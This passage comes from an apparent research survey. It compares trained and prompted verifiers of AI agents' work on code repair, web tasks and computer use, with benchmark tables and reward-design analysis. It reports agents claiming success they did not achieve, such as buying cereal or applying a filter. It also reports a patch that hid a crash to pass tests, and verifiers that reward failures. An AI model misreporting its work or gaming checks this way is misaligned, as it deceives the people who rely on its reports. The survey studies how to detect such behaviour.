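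The reading verifier seldom produces ties, but it relies heavily on the agent's account of its work. When Jain and colleagues trained a verifier on the patch alone, the result fell from 42.8% to 37.6%, even though the patch alone determines whether the hidden tests pass. Some of that drop reflects the loss of useful evidence, because a trajectory also contains the output of any tests the agent ran. But in one failed run that the verifier accepted, most of its attention went to the agent's claims of success, including a claim to have handled the edge cases.

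The combined method first keeps only the patches with the highest reading scores. It then ranks them by tests passed and uses the reading score to break ties. If two patches both pass seven tests, it picks one with a reading score of 0.8 over one with 0.6. A patch that passes nine tests but has a very low reading score never enters the ranking, which gives some protection against bad tests.

Training also helped with writing the tests. The combined result was 51.0% with the trained model's tests and 48.8% with tests from Agentless, a prompted system. In *EXECCRITIC*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) also trained a model to write tests, after finding that an untrained model's tests lowered a repair agent's success rate from 61.2% to 57.3%.

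### When the score becomes a reward

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, scaled the method up to about 100,000 trajectories from several agents. Choosing among 32 attempts, their verifier raised the success rate of Qwen3-Coder-Flash from 51.6% to 62.0% and that of the larger Qwen3-Coder-Max from 67.0% to 74.6%.

On the same attempts, the older verifier from Pan and colleagues reached only 51.2% and 65.4%, slightly worse than a single attempt. A likely reason is that it was trained on runs of up to 32,000 tokens. When Shum and colleagues tested different limits, only 12.5% of the newer runs fit within 32,000 tokens, and their own verifier reached 67.4% with that limit, compared with 74.4% at 256,000.

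A verifier that selects runs well can still be a bad reward in reinforcement learning. Shum and colleagues trained two verifiers that improved selection by 4.7 and 4.5 points. The agent improved steadily when they used the first as the reward, but training became unstable and collapsed when they used the second.

Selection depends only on which run gets the top score, whereas RL uses every score. Suppose an agent makes four attempts at one issue and two verifiers score them as follows:

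| Run | Outcome | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | Failure | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| 3 | Failure | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 4 | Failure | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Both verifiers give run 1 the highest score, so they are equally good at selection. But a method such as GRPO makes a run more likely if its score is above the group's mean. Verifier A's mean is 0.325, and only the success scores above it. Verifier B's mean is 0.65, and two of the three failures also score above it, so training would reinforce them too.

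Shum and colleagues propose two further measures. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. Calibration is whether the scores work as probabilities, so that about 90% of the runs with a score near 0.9 succeed. To measure it, they sort the runs into ten bins by score and compute

calibration error = Σ (runs in bin / all runs) × |success rate in bin − average score in bin|

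The verifier that worked as a reward had an AUC 0.095 higher than the other verifier's and about a third of the calibration error. The experiment doesn't show whether AUC or calibration mattered, because the verifiers differed in both and were trained on different data. Calibration may matter less than the paper suggests, because if a verifier overrates every run of an issue by the same amount, subtracting the group's mean score removes the error.

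The main RL experiment added the verifier's score to the test result. A passing run earned 1 plus its score, a failing run earned its score alone, and an unfinished one earned its score minus 0.5. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, a failure could never earn more than a success. The verifier mainly helped rank runs with the same test result. The resulting agent solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for an agent rewarded by tests alone, a difference of 15 issues. An agent rewarded by the verifier's score alone improved quickly at first but did worse in the later stages.

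A bad verifier lowered the agent's score far more than a good one raised it. On Terminal-Bench, the agent scored 30.0% with tests alone, 32.5% with the combined reward, and 15.0% with a poorly calibrated verifier trained on only 5,000 runs.

### Learning from code that survives

Hidden tests exist for benchmarks but seldom for ordinary work. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, looked for labels in about 150,000 pieces of real work by OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. Each piece runs from a user's request to the point where the agent reports that it has finished. Their main label is code survival:

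survival = agent's lines still in the final merged change / all lines the agent wrote

Only 4% of the pieces had this label, mostly because the researchers couldn't trace the rest to a specific merged change. To use the other 96% for training, they had OpenAI's o3 annotate every piece for up to 24 features, such as insufficient testing, a misunderstood request or a frustrated user. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter critic to predict both the features and whether all of the code would survive.

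The test used SWE-bench Verified, with eight attempts per issue, four by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four by Claude Opus 4.5. The table covers only the 148 issues where some attempts succeeded and others failed, so choosing a successful attempt every time would score 100%.

| Critic | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 57.9% |
| Trained on benchmark runs only | 45.6% |
| Trained with survival labels | 63.6% |
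| Trained with survival labels and the 24 features | 73.8% |

The best critic beat random choice by 15.9 points, or about 24 issues. Across all 500 issues in the benchmark, those 24 amount to a little under five points.

Some of this gain may come from recognising which agent made each attempt. The critic gained only 3.9 points when choosing among four Sonnet attempts and 2.6 when choosing among four Opus attempts. The mixed pool gives the critic more attempts to choose from, but it also lets the critic do well by preferring whichever agent succeeds more often. Always picking an Opus attempt would have been a useful baseline. The version without the 24 features varied more between agents, gaining 7.0 points on Sonnet's attempts and losing 8.1 on Opus's.

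Wang and colleagues also used the score to stop early, accepting the first attempt that scored above 0.5. This took 1.35 attempts on average instead of eight and beat random choice by 17.7 points. That gain is hard to interpret, because the critic trained only on benchmark runs gained 12.9 points in the same test, even though it did worse than random when choosing among eight attempts.

### Learning from a success and a failure

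The verifiers described so far return only a number. Hu and Chong trained theirs to explain its verdict as well. They used GPT-5.5's comparisons of a successful and a failed run on the same issue, which let GPT-5.5 concentrate on what differed between the runs. They then turned each comparison into separate analyses of the two runs, because the finished verifier would see only one run at a time. Each analysis summarises what the agent did, classifies its mistakes and explains why it succeeded or failed.

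After SFT on these analyses, the model was trained with RL on about ten times as many runs, with only test results as labels. SFT took about 15 hours on 128 processors, and RL took 533 hours on 128 newer processors.

Accuracy rose from 57% before training to 66% after SFT and 78% after RL. The SFT score was no better than answering "success" every time. The untrained model scored below that baseline mainly because many of its answers contained no readable verdict. When it gave one, it was right 66% of the time.

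SFT had introduced a tendency to reject successful runs. RL mostly corrected this, raising the share of successful runs that the verifier accepted from 67% to 85%. It barely changed the share of failed runs accepted, which went from 38% to 36%.

The results also vary with the source of the issues:

| Source of issues | Always "success" | After SFT | After SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 68% | 52% | 62% |
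| SWE-rebench | 65% | 71% | 78% |
| SWE-smith | 66% | 66% | 82% |

On R2E-Gym, the finished verifier is less accurate than approving every run. SWE-smith supplied 59% of the test runs, so it has the most influence on the overall figure. All the runs came from one agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B working in OpenHands. The only prompted reviewer in the comparison was the weak starting model.

In *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) had much less success with a 4-billion-parameter judge that gives its verdict without reasoning first. On 899 code-repair runs, its AUC was 0.531 before training, 0.645 after SFT and 0.530 after RL. They argue that no judge, trained or frontier, can do well here because the hidden tests that decide the outcome never appear in the trajectory. But Hu and Chong's verifier doesn't see the hidden tests either, yet it did better.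 Its larger size, its written reasoning or its much larger training set may account for the difference. The claim about frontier models also needs more support, since the paper's main comparison of them covers only web and tool-use tasks.

### From one verdict to a choice among many

How far can a developer trust a run that such a verifier accepts? It depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose 40 of 100 runs are good, and the verifier accepts 85% of good runs and 36% of bad ones, as Hu and Chong's does. It accepts 34 good runs and about 22 bad ones, so an accepted run is good about 61% of the time. In general,

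P(good | accepted) = s × a / (s × a + (1 − s) × b)

where s is the agent's success rate, a is the share of good runs accepted and b is the share of bad runs accepted. With an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, an accepted run is good 90% of the time. With one that succeeds 10% of the time, the figure is 21%. The same verifier looks excellent or nearly useless depending on whose work it checks.

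Suppose the agent makes several independent attempts, and we pick one at random from those the verifier accepts, or from all of them if it accepts none. The chance of picking a good run rises from 40% with one attempt to 59% with four and 61% with eight. More attempts can't raise it further, because a yes-or-no verdict doesn't rank the accepted runs. A verifier that gives scores can do better if good runs tend to score higher even among those accepted.

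Real attempts are far from independent, because some issues are easy for an agent and others are too hard. Gan and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.64 between the outcomes of runs on the same code-repair issue, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that all runs on an issue succeed or fail together. For example, a set of 100 issues has about this correlation if the agent always solves 23, never solves 43 and solves the other 34 half the time. The agent's overall success rate is still 40%. The table shows the percentage of issues solved in each case.

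| Attempts | Independent, with verifier | Independent, perfect choice | Correlated, with verifier | Correlated, perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 4 | 59 | 87 | 46 | 55 |
| 8 | 61 | 98 | 47 | 57 |

The verifier can affect the outcome only on the 34 issues where some attempts succeed and others fail, so its benefit falls from 21 points to 7. In SWE-Gym, the agent's attempts on the same issue also tended to succeed or fail together. The agent solved 20.6% of issues in one attempt. If its attempts were independent, 16 of them would have included a success on about 97% of issues, but they did so on only 42.8%.

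Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that the verifier's mistakes are independent. A verifier that misses a certain kind of fault can accept every attempt that has it. A verifier can also raise its accuracy by recognising which issues are easy, but this doesn't help it choose among attempts at the same issue. That may be why the critic trained only on benchmark runs chose worse than random on SWE-bench despite an above-chance AUC of 0.59.

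### Trained and prompted verifiers side by side

None of the five studies that trained a verifier of finished runs compares it, in its main results, with a strong prompted model reading the same attempts. The closest comparison is with Agentless, whose prompted tests reached 52.6% on Qwen3-Coder-Flash's attempts, while Shum and colleagues' verifier reached 62.0%. For Wang and colleagues, o3 would have been a natural prompted baseline because it had labelled their training data. They report that their trained critic produces the same annotations about 16 times faster than o3, but they don't report which of the two chooses better attempts.

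Across studies, prompted methods and trained verifiers recover similar shares of the possible gain. The checklist method in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* recovered 56% and 63% with two different agents, and Kwok and colleagues' prompted verifier recovered 25%. The trained verifiers in SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym recovered 51% and 28%. These figures aren't a sound basis for ranking the methods because the agents and the number of attempts differed, but they don't suggest a large advantage for training.

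*SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct comparison, with the same agents and issues throughout. Its verifier works during the run, as the critic in *Steer, Don't Solve* does. It scores the agent's next action before the agent carries it out. If the score is low, the agent proposes alternatives and carries out the one with the highest score. To train the verifier, the researchers tried several actions at each of 6,000 points in successful runs, and GPT-5.6 scored each action after seeing its result.

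The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks that two agents solved, and the cost relative to running each agent alone. The prompted method comes from Kwok and colleagues, here with each agent's own model as the verifier.

| Method | MiniMax-M2.7 | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 75.5 | 1.00 | 72.6 | 1.00 |
| Prompted choice among three finished runs | 75.9 | 3.50 | 74.3 | 4.19 |
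| Untrained 4B model, checking actions | 76.9 | 1.20 | 73.6 | 1.17 |
| Trained 4B model, checking actions | 77.2 | 1.09 | 74.3 | 1.13 |
| Perfect choice among three finished runs | 82.2 | 3.00 | 80.6 | 3.00 |

Training the verifier added 0.3 points with one agent and 0.7 with the other, both within the variation between repeated runs. Training more clearly changed how often the verifier intervened. With MiniMax-M2.7, the trained verifier asked for alternatives at 3.4% of steps and the untrained one at 12.6%. However, the cost figures exclude the cost of running the small verifier, and Zou and colleagues tuned the intervention thresholds for MiniMax-M2.7 on 202 of the 500 test issues.

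The trained verifier matched or beat a prompted reviewer choosing among three finished runs, at about a third of the cost or less. Most of that saving comes from checking actions instead of completing three runs, since checking actions with the untrained model cost almost as little.

### Errors in the labels

All of these results depend on tests correctly identifying which runs succeeded. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* describes a faulty patch for the plotting library Matplotlib that passed every official test. Saving certain figures crashed the program because one part of the code didn't pass on an object that another part needed. The patch returned an empty box of size zero whenever the object was missing, which hid the crash without supplying the object. A verifier trained on test results would learn to accept this patch.

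Tests can also reject good work, for instance by requiring behaviour that the issue never mentions. Shum and colleagues removed issues that no attempt had solved, since an unfair test is a common cause, but this also removes issues that are simply hard. They expect a large and varied training set to average out the remaining errors, which is reasonable for random ones. But if tests regularly accept patches that hide a crash, more data will only train the verifier to accept them too. SWE-bench won't reveal the problem, because it scores the verifier's choices with the same kind of tests.

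Code survival labels have different errors, because a developer may keep a bug that nobody has noticed or rewrite correct code to suit the project's style. They also measure something that benchmark tests seem to miss. The critic that Wang and colleagues trained only on benchmark runs had an AUC of 0.45 at predicting whether developers would keep an agent's code, slightly worse than guessing. A critic trained with survival labels and the 24 features had an AUC of 0.69.

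## Do trained verifiers work for web and computer-use agents?

Tasks like booking a hotel room or changing a setting in a slide program seldom have tests, so a verifier for web and computer-use agents usually has to judge from screenshots and logs. Trained verifiers with fewer than 10 billion parameters have matched or beaten prompted frontier models at this, sometimes at much lower cost. But most of their advantage is on sites or programs in their training data.

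### What the screen leaves out

Success depends on the state the agent leaves behind, such as a record in a hotel's database or the contents of a saved file, which a screenshot may not show. The agent's own account isn't reliable evidence either, because agents sometimes report success they didn't achieve.

Suppose a user asks for a hotel room on Friday 12 June. The agent clicks on 19 June, completes the booking and reports that it has reserved the 12th. The last page shows a reference number but no date.

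| What the verifier sees | Evidence about the date | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's report | "12 June" | Accepts a false claim |
| Final screenshot | None | Accepts because the booking went through |
| Action log | A click on a numbered page element | Can't tell which date the number stands for |
| Every screenshot | One calendar among dozens of screens | Overlooks it |
| Selected screenshots | The calendar, if the selection includes it | Depends on the selection |
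| Final page's structure as text | Only what that page contains, including hidden labels | Misses earlier steps and the visual layout |
| The live site | The date on the "My bookings" page | May run out of time or alter the booking |

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) measured some of these effects with GPT-4o mini as the judge, counting the runs that experts considered successful as positives. With the final screenshot, precision was 64.5% and recall 78.3%. With the page structure instead, precision fell to 61.5% and recall rose to 86.1%. With both, precision was 62.1%, no better than with the screenshot alone. Even with neither, precision was 60.7%, so this judge relied mostly on the agent's actions and reasoning.

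The GPT-4o judge was easy to mislead. In one run, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent put the right box in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that it had purchased the cereal. In another, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then claimed to have applied it, and the judge repeated the claim.

### Prompted judges against human labels

*AgentRewardBench* contains 1,302 runs by four models on five sets of web tasks, with labels from six experts. Where two experts labelled the same runs, they agreed 89.3% of the time. No prompted judge in the study reached 70% precision.

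| Evaluator | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Official rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o, with page structure | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with page structure | 68.8% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, with page structure | 64.3% | 89.8% |

The official rules are programs that check the result of each task. They accept fewer failed attempts than the judges do but reject almost half of the successful ones. For example, a rule that requires the exact answer "Acadia National Park" rejects a full sentence naming the park. On WebArena, a set of working copies of common kinds of website, the GPT-4o agent's success rate was 42.3% according to experts, 25.6% under the rules and 50.0% under the GPT-4o judge. The rules and the judge both scored a Qwen agent higher than the GPT-4o agent, while the experts scored the Qwen agent nine points lower.

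Choosing the screenshots more carefully helps. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced WebJudge, which first lists the key requirements of the task. It then describes each screenshot, rates its relevance from 1 to 5 and keeps the most relevant ones. Finally, it judges the run from the requirements, the chosen screenshots and the action log. It ignores the agent's final message because it often contains false claims. For the hotel booking, "12 June" would be a key requirement and the calendar should get a high relevance score.

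WebJudge agreed with people about 85% of the time on *Online-Mind2Web*, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. On *AgentRewardBench*, its precision was 73.7% with GPT-4o and 82.0% with o4-mini. Xue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to describe and rate the screenshots, while a general model still gave the verdict. This version reached 75.7% precision. Changing the general model therefore made more difference than training the screenshot rater. The trained rater saves money because the general model runs twice per trajectory instead of once for every screenshot.

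The method also works with a newer open model. In *StructAgent* (2026), a WebJudge-style evaluator using Qwen3.5-27B matched human labels on 129 of 150 runs. It wrongly accepted 7 runs and wrongly rejected 14.

### How far careful prompting can go

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a more elaborate prompted system, the Universal Verifier. It writes a rubric from the task alone, so that the agent's actions don't influence the criteria. It rates every screenshot's relevance to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones. It then scores the run against the rubric twice, once from the action log and again with the screenshots, which exposes claims that the screenshots contradict. A separate pass checks for side effects, such as a warranty that the user didn't ask for.

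The system also scores the agent's conduct and the result separately. An agent that finds the right product but can't get past a login wall can get full marks for conduct even though the user doesn't get the product.

Rosset and colleagues compared it with WebJudge and with the judge from WebVoyager, an older benchmark. The WebVoyager judge reads up to 30 screenshots and the agent's final answer, but no action log. They used two datasets. The first has 140 runs labelled at Microsoft, and the second has 106 labelled by outside annotators.

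| Judge | Failures accepted, first set | Successes rejected, first set | Failures accepted, second set | Successes rejected, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

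Moving the older judges to GPT-5.2 made them stricter, so they accepted fewer failures but rejected more successes. The Universal Verifier did better than either with the same model, so its design matters. The second set is the fairer test, because the verifier's designer had refined the system over 32 experiments on the first. Even on the second set, the annotators saw the verifier's rubric before they labelled the runs, which may have biased their labels towards its verdicts.

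The verifier's F1 of 0.65 and recall of 0.69 on the second set imply a precision of only about 60%. Precision was this low despite the 8% error rate on failures because few runs in that set had succeeded.

This kind of prompting takes a lot of work to develop. The expert spent three weeks on the system, which has about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts. When Claude Code was given the expert's design principles but not the prompts, it reached about 70% of the expert's agreement with human labels in a day. When it started from the expert's best version, it found further improvements.

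### Scoring actions before the agent takes them

A verifier that judges only finished runs catches a mistake too late if the agent has already paid for a hotel room on the wrong night. Ordinary best-of-N selection doesn't work for purchases either, since an agent can't book eight flights and keep the best one. In *Web-Shepherd*, Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025) therefore trained models with 3 and 8 billion parameters to score each proposed action.

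People wrote the tasks and demonstrated how to complete them. Several models then proposed other actions at each step, and the researchers filtered out those that looked like valid alternatives. This produced 40,000 pairs of better and worse actions. Web-Shepherd writes a checklist for the task, comments on the proposed action and labels each item "Yes", "In Progress" or "No". Its score uses the probabilities of the first two labels:

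score = (1 / number of items) × Σ [p(Yes) + 0.5 × p(In Progress)]

Suppose the hotel checklist has four items: find the hotel, set the date, enter the guest's details and confirm. If the first has a 100% chance of "Yes", the second a 60% chance of "In Progress", and the last two a 100% chance of "No", the score is (1 + 0.3 + 0 + 0) / 4, or 0.325. An action that sets the right date should score higher than one that sets the wrong date.

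On the WebArena part of the researchers' own benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter model ranked the right action first at every step in 85% of tasks, compared with 15% for GPT-4o with a checklist. But that part has only 69 examples, and a later benchmark reversed the result. Kim and colleagues estimate that their 3-billion-parameter model costs about a hundredth as much to run as GPT-4o and a tenth as much as GPT-4o-mini.

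### Familiar and unfamiliar sites

That benchmark comes from *WebArbiter* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026). It has 1,150 steps, each with one right action and four wrong ones, and a judge must prefer the right action to all four. Their own judge, also called WebArbiter, was trained from Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 pairs from the Web-Shepherd data. It first learned from 10,000 explanations by o3, which derive principles from the task and page and compare the actions against them. It then trained with RL on the remaining pairs, using the same right-or-wrong reward as RM-R1.

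All the training pairs came from the Mind2Web environment, so the other three columns show how well the training carries over. AssistantBench uses live websites, and WorkArena uses business software.

| Judge | Mind2Web | WebArena | AssistantBench | WorkArena | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 39.2 | 42.8 | 53.3 | 35.9 | 42.8 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 52.6 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 55.2 | 60.3 |
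| GPT-5, prompted | 62.4 | 71.6 | 63.3 | 64.6 | 65.5 |
| Web-Shepherd-8B | 73.7 | 43.9 | 30.0 | 25.5 | 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after RL alone | 86.0 | 35.8 | 33.6 | 37.9 | 48.3 |
| WebArbiter-7B | 89.5 | 68.7 | 70.0 | 70.2 | 74.6 |

The trained verifier Web-Shepherd beat GPT-4o by 21 points on Mind2Web but trailed it by at least 22 points in every other environment tested. Training Qwen with RL alone more than doubled its score on Mind2Web but lowered it on WebArena and AssistantBench. The gains carried over much better when Qwen was trained on o3's explanations before RL. WebArbiter beat the prompted model it was trained from by 17 to 34 points in the three environments it hadn't trained on.

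WebArbiter leads GPT-5 by an average of 9.1 points, but Mind2Web accounts for most of that lead. Across the 443 steps from the other environments, WebArbiter was right on about 308 and GPT-5 on about 300. That's still a good result for a model with 7 billion parameters, and it could save a lot of money in a search that scores every step.

Giving the judge more information may be an alternative to teaching it to reason. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) gives the judge a prediction of the page each action would lead to. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained only on the right choices, without explanations or RL, became competitive with WebArbiter when it had these predictions.

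### When the score steers the agent

Kim et al. and Zhang et al. both used their judges to guide agents on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks. At each step, the agent proposes five actions and carries out the one the judge prefers. The table gives success rates from the WebArbiter study, which took the first and third rows from the earlier study.

| Judge choosing the action | GPT-4o-mini as agent | GPT-4o as agent |
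|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 31.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 24.5% | 33.0% |
| Web-Shepherd-8B | 34.3% | 40.7% |
| WebArbiter-7B | 40.5% | 47.0% |

Both trained judges improved the agents a lot on sites outside the training data. Web-Shepherd helped far more than prompted GPT-4o-mini, even though GPT-4o-mini scored 13 points higher on the WebArena steps of the later benchmark. One possible reason is that the benchmark's wrong actions differ from the ones these agents propose. Neither study tested a prompted frontier model as the judge in this search, so it's unclear how much of the gain GPT-5 would have matched.

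### Looking beyond the screenshots

A verifier can also inspect the site or program after the agent stops. *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) splits this job between two models. A judge decides what to check and when to stop, and a probe clicks through the live program to find the evidence. The researchers trained only the judge.

Good instructions from the judge can make the probe much more effective. In one task, the judge had to check whether the Presenter Console setting was off. The trained judge's instructions included the menu path, Tools and then Options, and the probe found the setting in two steps. When a baseline judge's instructions named only the setting, the probe took nine steps and never found it.

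The judge first trained on examples from Kimi K2.6 whose verdicts matched the official checks, then trained with RL. Not using the probe increased both the reward for a correct verdict and the penalty for a wrong one. GRPO would need several verification attempts on the same finished run, but probing can alter the program, and repeating the agent's actions may not recreate the program's final state. The researchers therefore used one attempt per run and compared its reward with the average across other runs.

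Training used only OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks. The table shows how often the verdicts matched the official checks on OSWorld and on unseen mobile and web tasks.

| Judge | OSWorld | MobileWorld | WebArena-Verified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, prompted with examples | 81.4% | 66.3% | 58.5% | 68.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, prompted | 73.7% | 73.5% | 61.5% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, trained | 82.0% | 77.5% | 62.8% | 74.1% |

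On OSWorld, the trained judge scored about the same as GPT-5.4, and its score fell to 74.1% without the probe. Training raised the judge's score by 8.3 points on OSWorld, 4.0 on mobile tasks and 1.3 on web tasks. The web gain amounts to about one run in the set of 100.

GPT-5.4's poor results outside OSWorld are surprising because the prompted 4-billion-parameter model did better. The limit of two rounds of probing may be part of the reason, since an inconclusive verdict counts as wrong. GPT-5.4 might do better with more rounds. In one example, the task required notes on every slide, and GPT-5.4 requested a slide-by-slide comparison that never reached a verdict. The trained judge requested any slide without notes, since a single one would prove failure.

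The trained judge used 48% to 60% fewer probe tokens than GPT-5.4. These figures exclude the cost of running the judge, which should also be lower for a small model.

Wang and colleagues then used the verdicts as the reward for training a 4-billion-parameter agent. The share of 280 tasks that the agent solved at least once in four attempts rose from 43.9% to 47.1% with the trained judge and to 45.7% with the prompted version of the same model, a difference of four tasks between the two judges. On the 74 tasks that involved several applications, none of which the agent had trained on, the trained judge's advantage was two tasks. Better verdicts may well produce better agents, but these small differences are weak evidence for it.

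Reinforcement learning requires a verdict on every attempt, so cost alone can justify training a verifier. *OpenWebRL* (2026) used GPT-4.1 as its default judge, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to replace it, using 12,500 runs and GPT-4.1's verdicts on them.

### Labels without tests

Coding verifiers get their labels from hidden tests, whereas Web-Shepherd needed human demonstrations, which WebArbiter reused. VeriCUA had automatic labels only because OSWorld comes with a checking program for each task. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) calls such checks infeasible for its more varied tasks and uses a WebJudge-style judge instead. Labeling single steps by hand also takes a lot of work. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) has more than 67,000 human step labels for just over 300 long tasks.

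The labels are also less certain than test results. Rosset and colleagues re-examined 30 runs that the *AgentRewardBench* experts had marked as successful and judged eight of them failures under their own guidelines. People can reasonably disagree about whether an agent succeeded if it booked the right table through a website other than the one the user named.

This could change if checking programs become easy to write. In *OpenComputer* (2026), an agent writes a checking program for each application. The program reads the application's internal state, and the agent tests it against the real software and repairs it when it fails. That works for software in a sandbox, but a developer can't read the database of somebody else's hotel site.

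The evidence here is better than for code in one respect, because WebArbiter and VeriCUA both include a prompted frontier model judging the same work. But those models had fairly simple instructions or a fixed probing routine. Neither study tested a trained verifier against a prompted system as carefully built as the Universal Verifier.

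## Does a trained critic carry over to new tasks and new models?

Developers replace their agents every few months and give them new jobs, so a critic that needs retraining each time costs far more than one that doesn't. The web verifiers had their largest advantage on sites from their training data, which is a bad sign. But "new" can mean several things. A critic trained on one agent's patches for a web shop could later meet:

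- a new task, such as checking refunds that an agent issues to customers
- a new author agent of similar ability but different habits
- a stronger author agent, whose remaining mistakes are harder to find
- a new kind of output, such as advice during a run instead of a verdict at the end

A trained critic can handle one kind of change and fail at another. In experiments so far, trained critics have often helped agents they never trained with, including stronger ones, but they failed worst when they had to produce a different kind of output.

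### Judges that learned one format

Some evidence that trained critics carry over poorly comes from *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024), which tested four fine-tuned judges on each other's benchmarks. JudgeLM and PandaLM had been trained to compare two answers, Prometheus to grade one answer, and Auto-J to do both. The table shows accuracy on JudgeLM's comparison test and correlation with the reference grades on Prometheus's grading test, where 1 is perfect.

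| Judge | Trained to | Comparing | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | Compare | 82.4% | 0.40 |
| PandaLM-7B | Compare | 66.4% | 0.42 |
| Auto-J-13B | Do both | 77.8% | 0.61 |
| Prometheus-13B | Grade | 24.6% | 0.86 |
| GPT-4, prompted | – | 84.2% | 0.74 |

Prometheus beat GPT-4 at grading but was right on only a quarter of the comparisons between answers. When the researchers had it grade each answer separately and then compared the grades, its accuracy rose to 54.2%. Much of the failure therefore came from the format, and a developer could partly avoid it by having the judge grade answers one at a time, as it was trained to do.

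The judges had also stopped responding to instructions. JudgeLM and PandaLM did not explain their reasoning before the verdict when prompted to. Telling Auto-J and Prometheus to look for a specific problem, such as toxicity, barely changed their accuracy. On pairs where the wrong answer was the more polished one, the four judges were right 17% to 47% of the time, compared with 64% to 77% for GPT-4.

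Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning turned the models into single-task classifiers. To support this, they trained DeBERTa, a classifier about a twentieth of JudgeLM's size that can't write explanations, on the same data. It scored 81.3% on JudgeLM's test, almost the same as JudgeLM.

This finding is partly out of date. The judges were small models from 2023, most of them trained on one format. FARE, which was later trained on five kinds of judging task, outperformed its starting model in a wide range of tests. The study of the 2023 judges also compares them with GPT-4 rather than with their own starting models, so it doesn't show how much of their weakness came from training.

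### Newer authors and unseen questions

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested judges separately on answers from new models and on new questions. They divided nine open models into an older group that solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems and a newer group that solved 42% to 50%. Each test pair contained a right and a wrong answer from the same model, so a judge couldn't succeed by recognising the better model.

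They trained judges on one group's answers, using example judgments from GPT-4o, and tested them on both groups' answers. The table shows how judges trained with both SFT and DPO scored on questions not in the training data. A judge had to be right in both answer orders, so guessing would score 25%.

| Starting model | Untrained, on newer answers | Trained on older, tested on older | Trained on older, tested on newer | Trained on newer, tested on newer |
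|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.8% | 58.5% | 55.3% | 59.3% |
| Ministral-8B | 29.1% | 56.7% | 53.3% | 60.9% |
| Mistral-24B | 38.0% | 71.4% | 65.2% | 71.1% |

The judges trained on older answers lost 3 to 6 points on newer ones. The untrained models also lost 3 to 5 points, so the newer answers are probably just harder to judge, though Singh and colleagues take the drop as evidence that judges aren't future-proof. The difference between the last two columns, 4 to 8 points, is a better measure of the harm from outdated training. That's worth fixing, but even the outdated judges beat their untrained versions by 24 to 28 points.

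Retraining on newer answers has little downside, since the retrained judges scored within three points of the old ones on older answers. The researchers also gave judges trained on older answers with DPO alone a shorter round of training on newer ones. This added only 0 to 3 points on unseen questions, compared with 4 to 7 for training from scratch on the newer answers.

New questions caused a larger drop for the biggest judge. The Mistral-24B judge trained on newer answers scored 81.3% on fresh answers to questions from its training data and 71.1% on new questions. The untrained model scored about 38% on both, so the new questions were no harder. The two smaller judges lost about six points. A test that reuses training questions will therefore overstate a judge's ability, even if all the answers are new.

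Newer training data added only 3 to 4 points with the same method on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from 14 fields. The study did not include a prompted frontier judge, so it shows how training becomes outdated but not when a general model would be the better choice.

### A critic trained with one small agent

The best evidence on transfer between agents comes from a critic called Caddie. Polezhaev and colleagues trained it by rewarding it when the agent eventually succeeded, mainly on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require linking two to four facts. The critic and the agent both started as Qwen3-4B, and only the critic was trained.

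During training, a program interrupts the agent at a random point in its first ten steps. The critic reads the work so far and writes 16 alternative pieces of advice. The agent continues from that point once with each piece of advice, and the outcome sets the reward. In the main tests, the agent decides when to ask for advice, up to three times.

Interrupting the agent at random seems to help the critic transfer. When the researchers instead trained the critic only at points where the agent had asked for help, it did about as well on the training task but transferred less consistently. They suggest this is because different agents ask for help at different points.

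The table shows the percentage of 200 held-out questions that each agent answered correctly when it could search 20 supplied passages. Each agent made eight attempts per question.

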